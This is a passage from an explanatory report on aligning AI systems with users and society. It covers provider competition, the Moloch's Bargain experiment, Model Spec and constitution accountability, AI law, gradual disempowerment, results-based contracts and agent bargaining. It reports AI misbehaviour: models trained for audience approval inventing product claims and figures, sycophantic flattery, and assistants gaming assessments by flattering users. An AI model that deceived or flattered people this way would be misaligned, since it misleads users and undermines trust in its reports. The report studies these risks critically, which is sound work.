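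The ETHICS test is weak evidence about real companies, since one language model simulated both the human and all the providers. Any moral error in the model would appear on both sides and count as agreement. The film and survey tests are better because they use real people's judgements. But all three tests measure average error, while the theorem requires the error to be small for every action in every situation. A company's commercial interests may also be quite different from its model's survey answers.

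The researchers also computed equilibria for small invented markets and one based on film ratings, with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second provider. This suggests a market may not need hundreds of companies to serve users well, provided their interests differ in the right way.

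### One model for everyone, or one for each user

A real provider has many users who want different things. Four of the five researchers addressed this problem in a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). It compares providers that can give each user a different conversation rule with providers that must give everyone the same one.

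If providers can personalise and their biases cancel out for each user individually, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. Without personalisation, the same condition doesn't guarantee this, and there can be an equilibrium in which no user learns anything useful from the models.

One of the paper's examples shows how a new user can make an existing user worse off. The existing user can either guess which of two equally likely facts is true or take a safe option. A correct guess is worth 1 to her, and the safe option is worth two-thirds. Her provider's interests match hers, so it tells her the answer. Then a second user arrives with the same choice, and the provider gains a lot if the second user takes the safe option. If the provider must treat both users alike, it does best by telling neither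 of them anything, and the first user gets two-thirds instead of 1. If it can personalise, it keeps telling the first user the truth.

The follow-up also tested the conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. Mixtures of more models fitted the groups' opinions better, but some groups were consistently harder to match. When providers can't personalise, the guarantee for a group gets weaker the less weight any provider gives it. For the worst-covered group, the best single model multiplied errors by about 7 and the worst by more than 10,000. Adding one or two models reduced this factor by orders of magnitude. The models therefore differed enough for one to cover groups that another neglected, although they were only answering surveys, without competing for users.

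Users must be able to judge the models that providers offer them. Personalisation makes this harder, which the theory leaves out. A user with a personalised model has to find out for herself whether it is any good, because she can't rely on reviews, public tests and her friends' experience as she could if everyone got the same model.

### Moloch's Bargain

In 2025, researchers tested what happens when language models learn to compete for an audience's approval. They called the result Moloch's Bargain, after a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and defined it as gaining competitive success by giving up alignment.

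The study used two fairly small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini played the audience, taking on a character and choosing between two competing texts.

One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught a model to imitate the texts that the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what audience members thought of the texts. GPT-4o then checked each model's writing for problems. The table shows the results of text feedback for an audience with individual biographies. A model's gain is its win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

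| Contest and model | Gain (points) | Share of texts with each problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Unsupported figures: 5.7% → 7.2%; populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Unsupported figures: 5.1% → 6.4%; populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
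| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Unsupported figures: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Unsupported figures: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one example, the source described a case for a sports watch without mentioning its material, and the trained model advertised it as silicone. In another, a news article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

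The problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. The researchers' summary gives the changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. It reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent is Llama's rise from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, which is smaller than the usual difference between runs of the untrained model.

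The checks were also crude. They counted any figure that wasn't in the source as disinformation, even if it was correct, and they counted populist language as a problem, though it may be sincere. When the researchers described the audience only by traits such as age, sex and income, the problems increased in just 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose every time, but unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average.

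A simulated audience may also reward things that people wouldn't. The researchers therefore showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, so the training made the pitches more appealing to people. But the participants couldn't check the products, and the researchers note that real customers might know enough to penalise invented claims. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase deception, but a poor guide to how much it would do so in a real market.

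### Choosing on benefit or on appeal

These findings don't contradict the theorems, because the users in the two cases know different things. The doctor knows how well each model would serve her on average and chooses on that basis. The simulated shoppers saw two descriptions and never received the product, so the false claim about silicone could only help sales.

The providers also want different things. In the theorems, they want to influence what the user does, while in the simulations they only want her to choose them. This changes what happens to the shared bias towards prolonged answers. Suppose a prolonged answer is still worth 0.5 to the user and a brief one 0.6, but the prolonged one feels as if it were worth 0.7:

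| | User chooses on true benefit | User chooses on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Providers profit from prolonged answers, whoever supplies them | Answers can stay prolonged | Answers become prolonged |
| Providers profit only when she chooses them | Answers become brief | Answers become prolonged |

Competition for customers can therefore overcome a shared bias, but only if users can tell what is good for them. If they can't, even a provider that doesn't want to prolong conversations has to do so or lose its users. In that case competition makes things worse, because a monopoly would at least be free to give brief answers.

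For most AI products, competition probably has mixed effects, because users can judge some answers better than others. A programmer can run the code a model gives her and stop using the model if the code keeps failing. Someone who asks whether she was right to leave her husband may never find out whether the answer was wise, and she may prefer the model that takes her side. Competition could therefore improve an assistant's code while making its advice worse. The users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial were judging it by its appeal, and a rival that copied it might have won some of them over.

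Like the first welfare theorem, these results don't cover bystanders, so even a user who judges perfectly protects only herself. For example, if a campaign manager wants speeches that stir up hatred and can tell exactly which model writes them best, competition will help her get them.

### The cost of switching

The theorems also assume that the user will switch to a better model, however small the improvement. In the two-drug example, the honest chatbot is better than the biased one by only 0.05. If switching software is more trouble to the doctor than that improvement is worth, the maker of B can't win her over with honest advice, and the maker of A can go on recommending its own drug to everyone.

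The proof can be adapted to allow for this. If she switches only for a gain larger than *s*, a provider can keep her while serving her worse than an aligned one would, by up to the larger of *s* and 2ε. When the providers' biases cancel exactly, her protection depends entirely on how easily she can leave.

Leaving a product can be hard even when it is free, as it was for the TikTok users who would have had to quit alone. Most of that difficulty probably doesn't apply to AI assistants, since a user's friends don't have to move with her. But an assistant that has stored two years of information about her work, health and family is hard to replace with one that has none. That memory also lets a provider personalise its model. The feature that improves the guarantee for users with different values may therefore make it harder for them to leave when a provider stops serving them well.

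## Who answers for the values an AI system carries

A user who can't easily leave a provider may still get it to change its model, if she can find out what the model is supposed to do and someone is required to consider her complaint. For people who never chose the system, this is the only protection. Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to screen applicants, and the tool rejects a woman because she has changed jobs three times in two years. She isn't a customer of the model's provider or the tool's operator, so she can't punish either by switching.

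Somebody decided, perhaps without noticing, that a steady job matters more than a perfect record of paying rent. A system has value accountability when people know who chose its values and on what grounds, and those affected can have them changed. That gives four tests:

- Somebody has published the values.
- Whoever chose them gives reasons.
- Outsiders can check the values against what the system does.
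- The people affected can get the values changed.

A company could pass the first three and still keep the tenant out with a rule it has explained well and described accurately. But she can hardly use the fourth without the others, because she can't contest a rule she has never seen.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A chatbot's values used to be mostly implicit in how people rated its answers. Anthropic argued in 2023 that written principles make those values easier to understand and adjust. It now publishes Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec.

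On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the document. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from it in which a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider that she once said she likes predictable hours, but it should state that assumption and let her correct it. The tenant would also benefit from being able to see and correct the model's assumptions about her, but she isn't the one talking to it.

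Anthropic is more specific about who chose the values. It names Amanda Askell as the constitution's primary author and credits four other main contributors. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec.

Neither document covers everything that affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines, which may reflect concerns about commercial viability or the company's reputation. Operators add their own instructions, which Claude will keep confidential if asked, though it shouldn't deny that they exist. The rule about changing jobs is probably in the operator's instructions, if anyone wrote it down, so the tenant might not find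 it even after reading everything the provider has published.

Both companies give reasons, and some are substantial enough to debate. Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement for now, because training may have given it flawed values that it can't detect. Reasons are less useful when they avoid the hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi observes that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five values, but the values often conflict. He complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so readers can't tell what OpenAI wants when the choice is difficult.

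### Comparing the documents with behaviour

OpenAI argues that publishing the Model Spec, its target for model behaviour, helps people tell whether odd behaviour is intended or a mistake. In March 2026 it released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the spec's statements as possible. It reports that newer models follow the spec better, though part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

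OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. When a model departs from it, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has failed or hasn't implemented that behaviour yet. A target date for each new rule would fix most of this.

When Anthropic released Claude's current constitution in January 2026, it warned that Claude might not always live up to it. The company promises to report departures from the constitution in the system cards it publishes about its models, but it decides what to look for. Anthropic also prefers cultivating good judgement to writing strict rules, and it concedes that this makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. For example, two testers may disagree on whether a model showed enough care for someone's long-term wellbeing, though they will usually agree on whether it explained how to make a nerve agent.

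Outsiders also see far fewer conversations than the companies do. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for a user to act against her own values in about one in 6,000 Claude conversations. A researcher who collected 1,000 similar conversations would have only a 15 per cent chance of seeing even one case, and would need about 18,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

Users can't verify a company's promises about its intentions, such as OpenAI's about revenue and ads, through any number of conversations with its AI system. They would need access to training records, which the company can withhold unless the law requires it to share them.

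### Who can change the values

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of its employees approves the final version. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, but as with its surveys, nobody outside the company can overrule it.

In the October revision, for example, OpenAI left unchanged its red-line principles, which commit it to human safety and human rights. But it changed the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, so that users can now explicitly override it. thezvi spotted the change because OpenAI published it. He was sorry to see it, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. All he could do about it was criticise it in public.

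When Anthropic, operators and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's own decision-making processes get the final say. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse if the company asks for something unethical, and it asks current Claude models for feedback on the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi writes that the first question about any constitution is how and when it will be amended. Anthropic expects to revise the document as its understanding improves, which leaves the timing and content of the changes to Anthropic.

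Under the constitution, Claude should ask whether anyone who seeks power uses a fair process, is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly. Anthropic's power over Claude does well on openness and fairly well on process, since Anthropic counts building better products as a fair way to gain power. It does worst on checks, because the people Claude affects can't vote Anthropic's leaders out.

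Anthropic's usage policy offers the tenant more than the constitution does. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes a version that takes effect on 12 November 2026. When Claude is used in decisions about matters such as people's finances, legal rights or essential services, a qualified human must oversee it and the people affected must be told that AI was involved. Both requirements existed before, as Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* notes. If renting a flat counts, the tenant would at least know to complain about the AI. But the policy governs Anthropic's customers, so she would probably have to rely on Anthropic to enforce it, and it doesn't entitle her to have the rule about job changes removed.

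### The case for law and shared norms

Company documents do worst on the fourth test, a problem legal systems have worked on for centuries. That is one reason to align AI to institutions instead of to a company's text or a user's wishes. Hadfield (2025) makes this case in *Alignment is social*. Her "institutions" include courts and legislatures, and also the informal ways colleagues settle whether it was all right to leave the milk out.

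One of her examples is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward. A human worker on the same terms walks round it because she knows that her employer might dock her pay or fire her, and that her neighbours would think she was an idiot. Her contract doesn't cover vases either, but the rules and customs around it supply the missing terms.

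*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) develops the same idea. It treats a model's reward as an incomplete contract, like the ones that lead companies to pay for clicks, and draws on norms, economics and law for ways to handle what the contract omits. For example, a model that doesn't account for local norms might answer a request for a fun evening by suggesting a bar in a place where alcohol is illegal.

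Another advantage of law over any one person's values is that it contains compromises people have tested in real disputes. Legislators, landlords and tenants have argued for decades over which grounds a landlord may use to reject someone. An AI that followed the resulting law would start from those compromises. A tenant who thought the law had been broken could go to a court, which would have to hear her and give reasons for its decision. If the law itself was unfair, she could campaign to change it.

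Hadfield doubts that an AI can get these benefits from a written constitution alone. A phrase such as "due process" is deliberately vague, and it gets its practical meaning only from institutions that determine who may give evidence and how judges settle their disagreements. OpenAI similarly compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to deal with situations nobody foresaw. But OpenAI writes the text, interprets it and decides what to do about complaints, so people have little reason to trust its decisions as they would those of an independent court.

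Developers can't simply copy today's norms into a model, because norms change. Hadfield gives the example of mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. She therefore wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts. Her laboratory is testing whether AI agents do this better if they observe what the group punishes, including breaches of "silly rules" that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. She also suggests that juries of ordinary citizens judge whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable, which would be the closest thing the tenant has to a hearing.

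Stańczak and colleagues include an objection to their own approach, which is that calling alignment an incomplete contract makes it sound as if the problem is that designers lack information, when it is first a political question about who decides. They suggest treating the gaps in a model's objectives as an opportunity for its users, in schools or hospitals for example, to help decide what it should aim for. This is appealing, but somebody still has to settle disagreements between teachers and parents, so institutions are still needed.

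### The critique of individualism

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) argues that most alignment research wrongly treats society as a collection of individuals, so that aligning an AI to society means combining what each person values. Sarkar and Faik say that even Stańczak and colleagues reduce institutions to a deal between a principal and an agent. This leaves out how markets, professions, religions and states influence people's values. A researcher who measures a model's values can find that the model favours people with steady jobs without learning why.

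Sarkar and Faik would look at the decisions behind the model, such as whom the company hired to rate answers, how it resolved their disagreements and who defined harm. They would ask which institution's way of thinking guided each decision. Markets and professions, for instance, differ in who has authority and what counts as a good reason.

They distinguish between hybrid and hijacked reasoning. Reasoning is hybrid when a company gives affected communities a substantive role in its decisions, so that community values guide it along with its other aims. It is hijacked when the company only borrows the language of community to advance its own aims. This distinction would help in judging public consultations, since one could check what a company did when the public wanted something that would cost it money.

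Some of their methods are less convincing. One is to count phrases in a company's documents, with "return on investment" as a sign of corporate thinking and "fairness metrics" as a sign of professional thinking. A company that used the language of fairness for its own ends would still score well. They also propose interviews and direct observation, which would be harder for a company to manipulate but need its cooperation.

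The critique is right that people's past shapes their preferences, and this matters most for people who have learned to want little. But we still need to ask individuals. If everyone in a town thinks that people who change jobs are unreliable, the tool that rejected the tenant fits the local norm, and she may be the only person with a reason to point out that the norm is unfair.

### When institutions stop needing people

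An AI aligned to law inherits the law's flaws, including the influence of those who paid to shape it. Hadfield admits that American law has given corporations free-speech rights that let them "buy politicians", and that society has failed to develop institutions that control the most powerful companies. If AI companies shape the rules for AI, aligning a model to those rules still serves the companies' interests.

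Law also changes slowly. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and again ten weeks later, a pace few legislatures could match. Hadfield sees some value in slowness, because people need to know that what they do today will still be acceptable tomorrow. But a rule written for one generation of chatbots may not cover what the next one does.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system rebels and everyone obeys the law.

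Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on AI companies. A general strike that halves wages costs it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to listen to the strikers. If the two shares are reversed, the same strike costs it only 10 per cent, while the AI companies can threaten to take away 80 per cent by leaving, up from 20. People can still vote and strike, but striking achieves much less. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so people who lose influence over one of them may find it harder to use the others to win it back.

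Anthropic also worries that AI could make it easier to seize power illegitimately. People who have done this have always needed many others to cooperate, and some of them refused. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. This could be a safeguard, but it replaces the separate consciences of thousands of soldiers and officials with a disposition that one company trained.

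When an audience member raised a similar concern, Hadfield replied that aligning AI to human institutions doesn't mean letting it take part in them, and that society can still decide whether AI agents may vote or sit on juries. Her reply answers the worry about AI judges but not the one about strikes, because people could lose their leverage even if every voter and judge remained human.

The argument isn't conclusive. Rich democracies spend a great deal on retired people, who do little paid work, so institutions don't serve only those they need. But retired people vote, and they have children who work and who expect to retire. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when most of them are economically unnecessary. That is a good reason to use law as a limit on AI rather than abandon it, since people who have lost their economic leverage will need their legal rights more.

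### How AI companies govern themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The tenant may well be among the people affected, but she can't sue if the directors ignore her. Only shareholders can, and they need to own between them at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

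The difference is large for a company of OpenAI's size. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make a 2 per cent stake worth about $28 billion. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. A listing would therefore let far more shareholders go to court over the company's mission. It would also bring in investors who buy the shares for their returns and watch the quarterly results, most of whom would have little reason to bring such a case.

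A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also choose their own successors. These arrangements give people other than investors a say, but those people don't answer to the public either.

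In its constitution, Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission, because the money pays for research and gives it influence over the industry. It also acknowledges that it is under commercial pressure, and thinks a wiser civilisation would develop AI with less of it. But the argument that commercial success serves the mission can justify almost any concession that keeps the company competitive.

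In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

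The change has a reasonable defence. Suppose two companies are evenly matched, and each gets a benefit of 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company gets 1 more by carrying on than by pausing, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A company that keeps its promise to pause alone loses its place in the market, and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

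But even if every company adopted Anthropic's new condition, it would bind at most one of them at a time, because only one can have a significant lead. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, it would bind none. Something outside the companies, such as a law or an enforceable agreement, has to change what each gains by carrying on.

Anthropic made the change openly, so critics could see it and object, but the people the pledge was meant to protect had no say in it. The same rivalry affects promises about values, such as a promise not to make an assistant habit-forming.

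### What the law requires

A law could bind all competitors at once, but most new AI laws deal with safety and leave companies free to choose their models' values.

| Rule | Main requirements | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), in force since January 2026 | Tell users who might be misled that they are talking to an AI; publish a protocol for conversations about suicide; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Mostly safety |
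| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Values, in harmful cases |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Document how the model was designed; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks | Some values, mostly safety |
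| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and make no misleading statements about following it | Safety |
| New York City's hiring law (Local Law 144), enforced since July 2023 | Commission a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary | One value, equal treatment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | Depends on what the auditor examines |

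California's companion law does well on the fourth test because someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But the duties it imposes on operators are narrow. An earlier draft would have stopped them from using reward patterns that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. The woman who talks to a chatbot every night is an adult who knows it is a machine, so the law does little about how the company competes for her time.

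The European ban on manipulation comes closer to her problem because it concerns how a system influences people's choices. It would cover a companion app that used guilt to keep her from logging off, but only if this distorted her decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. Wasting an hour of her time each night might well not count as significant harm.

The EU's documentation duty may be the most useful of these rules for holding providers accountable for their models' values. A provider has to record its key design choices, the reasons for them and what it designed the model to optimise for. A regulator could compare that record with a public promise, such as OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for revenue. But providers give the record to regulators only on request and don't have to publish it. The EU has also postponed its stricter duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses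 such as hiring, and until August 2028 for some products.

American state laws on the most advanced models mainly concern catastrophes. California's SB 53 makes a company answerable for misleading statements about its safety plan, but it has no similar rule for a document like the Model Spec. General consumer-protection law against deceptive claims might cover some of the promises in such a document. Under SB 53, developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit of the model's values. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm.

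New York City's hiring law shows that an audit can check a value if someone first turns that value into a number. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.75. The employer has to publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so the public has to decide what is acceptable. The law doesn't help the tenant, because it covers jobs and not housing.

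The White House accord has the broadest industry support and the least legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An external auditor with access to training records could check promises that other outsiders can't. But courts can't enforce the accord, so a company could dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked. The other five would then have to decide whether to keep paying for audits that their rival had escaped.

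## Designs that try to make markets answer to individual values

An auditor may catch a company breaking a promise, but the company will still earn money the same way. If longer conversations bring in more revenue, it has a reason to look for permitted ways to lengthen them. Some designs try to remove that reason by changing what sellers earn money for, or by giving buyers a better agent. Others let users control part of the product, or have the state make harmful products expensive or illegal.

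### Paying for results

*Market Intermediaries* (Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord, Meaning Alignment Institute, June 2025) proposes AI market intermediaries, agents that buy for a pool of consumers and pay suppliers according to the benefit those consumers report or show. No provider will negotiate with one person over a $20 monthly subscription, but a provider might accept payment by results from a pool of ten thousand such customers, which is worth $200,000 a month.

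The institute explains the design with car repair, where customers usually can't tell good work from bad. It has five parts:

- The assessor finds out what each customer wants, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good, and later checks whether she got it.
- The bundler groups customers with similar cars or faults and finds garages that suit them.
- The contract builder sets a lowest and a highest price for a job, with the final payment depending on how well the car runs over, say, six months or two years.
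- The central mechanism gives each group of customers to a garage, based on its bid, its confidence and its record.
- Working capital, as a loan or insurance, saves the garage from waiting two years for its money.

The gap between the two prices helps sort good garages from bad ones. Suppose a wide contract pays $600 if the car runs well for six months and $300 if it doesn't, while a narrow one pays $520 or $450. A garage whose repairs last nine times in ten expects $570 from the wide contract and $513 from the narrow one. A garage whose repairs last half the time expects $450 and $485. Each garage expects to earn more from the contract that fits its quality, so customers can infer from its choice a quality they couldn't have judged for themselves.

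Contracts like this already exist. Airlines pay for some maintenance by the hours a plane can fly, cloud computing companies tie payment to how reliably their machines run, and some insurers pay clinics by their patients' health. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, such contracts appear only where the benefit is easy to quantify, checking it is cheap, and neither side knows much more than the other. The institute expects AI to extend them to vaguer benefits by interviewing people cheaply and acting as a neutral third party.

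The existing contracts are weak evidence for that. An airline and an engine maker are both experts, and they can agree on whether a plane flew without having to judge whether the flight was meaningful. Health care is a closer comparison, but the institute's examples include capitation, which usually means paying a clinic a fixed sum per patient. This rewards the clinic for keeping people healthy, but also for treating them less.

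### When the result depends on the buyer

One reader of the institute's proposal pointed out that a gym can't make its members turn up, train properly or eat well. Garages can't control how their customers drive, either. If identical repairs last 90 per cent of the time for careful drivers and 60 per cent for careless ones, the wide contract pays the garage an average of $570 for a careful driver and $480 for a careless one. Garages would prefer to turn careless drivers away. The intermediary could pay more for difficult customers, but garages would then have a reason to describe everyone as difficult.

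An AI assistant has even less control over how its user's life goes. To separate its effect from other influences, the intermediary could assign assistants to its members at random and compare the groups. Suppose members rate their lives out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a good assistant adds one point. The intermediary would need about 6,300 people on each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large pool could provide that many people, but the comparison would detect only benefits that thousands of members share.

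Providers would also have an incentive to cheat the assessor. The institute expects garages to try bribing customers for false reviews. An assistant wouldn't need bribes, because it talks to the customer every day and could flatter her into thinking she is doing well. Users who approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o might have told an assessor that it benefited them. The assessor could rely on facts instead, such as how often a customer saw her friends, but then the provider would be optimising a proxy again.

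To keep intermediaries honest, the institute wants them to be audited non-profits that compete for members and use transparent assessments. Auditing should help. But suppliers can see what a transparent assessment rewards and aim for that. Competition works only if members can tell which intermediary measures their benefit best, and people join intermediaries because they find such judgments hard.

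One advantage of this design over separate assistants is that a contract can cover a group. For example, an intermediary could pay a café only if four friends all enjoyed their Friday there. The Meaning Alignment Institute chose social life for its first test, in which an AI would ask 200 people what was missing from their lives and spend money on activities to provide it. The institute asked for $185,000, including $20,000 for the AI to spend, and planned to compare the results with participants' ordinary spending.

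Donors funded the project, and the Meaning Alignment Institute reported that it was well under way. In August 2025 the institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to try an AI that suggests small activities with friends, but the institute had published no results in its newsletter by April 2026. Even a success would not answer the hardest objection, which is that cheats might ruin the system at a larger scale. The institute admitted in its funding request that a group of 200 participants wouldn't include them.

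### Agents that bargain for their users

Each person could have an AI agent negotiate with everyone else's agents, rather than join a pool. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that such agents could settle many conflicts that now need regulation. His argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who observed that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and his neighbour could make a deal that left both better off. Usually they can't, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. AI agents might do all this for almost nothing.

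Suppose a delivery truck would save $5 by cutting through a street of 40 households. Thirty-nine of them would each accept 10 cents to put up with the fumes, but one has a child with asthma and wants $3. Together they want $6.90, so the truck takes the longer route. No official needs to know which child has asthma. The example applies Hayek's argument for prices to traffic fumes, which have never had a price.

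The result depends on who starts with the right. If the truck's operator is entitled to use the street, the households have to pay to keep the truck away. The family that wanted $3 may have only $1 to spare, and the others may offer 5 cents each. The total of $2.95 is too little, so the truck drives through and its operator pays nobody. Krier accepts this point. He would start from existing legal rights and change them through democratic politics.

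Bargaining can also fail when someone holds out for more. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each has a reason to demand a very high price. Krier suggests that homeowners privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software use these figures to offer them all the same price. He thinks homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, since overstating their minimum wouldn't increase anyone's payment.

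That is true for most of the homeowners but not for the one who wants the most. Suppose three of them would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer would pay up to $240,000 in total. The lowest common price all three would accept is $50,000. If the third homeowner claims to need $80,000, all three get $80,000 and the deal still goes through. She doesn't know the developer's limit, so her claim is risky, but the risk may be worth taking.

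Krier's further safeguard is to tax people on the price they claim, so that exaggeration costs money. At 1 per cent, the extra $30,000 would cost her $300 a year. But a pensioner who sincerely wouldn't leave her home for less than $2 million would owe $20,000 a year, which a rich neighbour with the same attachment could pay more easily.

### What economists expect from such agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make markets more efficient. An agent can compare thousands of products, ignore uninformative advertising, and pick a phone contract that fits how its user really uses her phone. Companies would earn less from customers' mistakes, and would have more reason to make better products if demand shifted towards them.

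Much depends on who supplies the agent. A user might bring her own, which can compare shops and remember what she likes. Or she might use the platform's agent, which would probably work better on that platform but might steer her towards whatever the platform prefers to sell. A platform could also block other agents or make them work badly.

Easier bargaining also creates problems for other people. If everyone's agent sends a tailored application for every job, employers have to read far more applications and may choose worse. Companies may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. An agent that tells a seller exactly what its user wants may get her a better product, but it may also reveal how much she would pay. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open how buyers and sellers would divide the gains.

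### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings with one another. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then negotiated without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. People were mostly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

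The researchers ran the market four times, but employees exchanged goods based on only one of the runs. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median item cost $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

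People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus, a split that could easily be chance. Instructions to haggle hard had no clear effect either.

Instructions may matter more in other settings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote prompts for negotiating agents than when they negotiated for themselves. The participants in Anthropic's experiment were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and all had the same budget. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that a better agent gets better prices, but it couldn't show what happens when the people with the best agents also have the most money.

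Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use "agentic inequality" to mean differences in people's access to agents and in what those agents can do. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give people vouchers for agents. The comparison with phones is doubtful, because a negotiating agent needs to be at least as good as its opponent, while a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has. Shahidi and colleagues also note that if an agent does better with more computing power, people may spend more on it when more is at stake.

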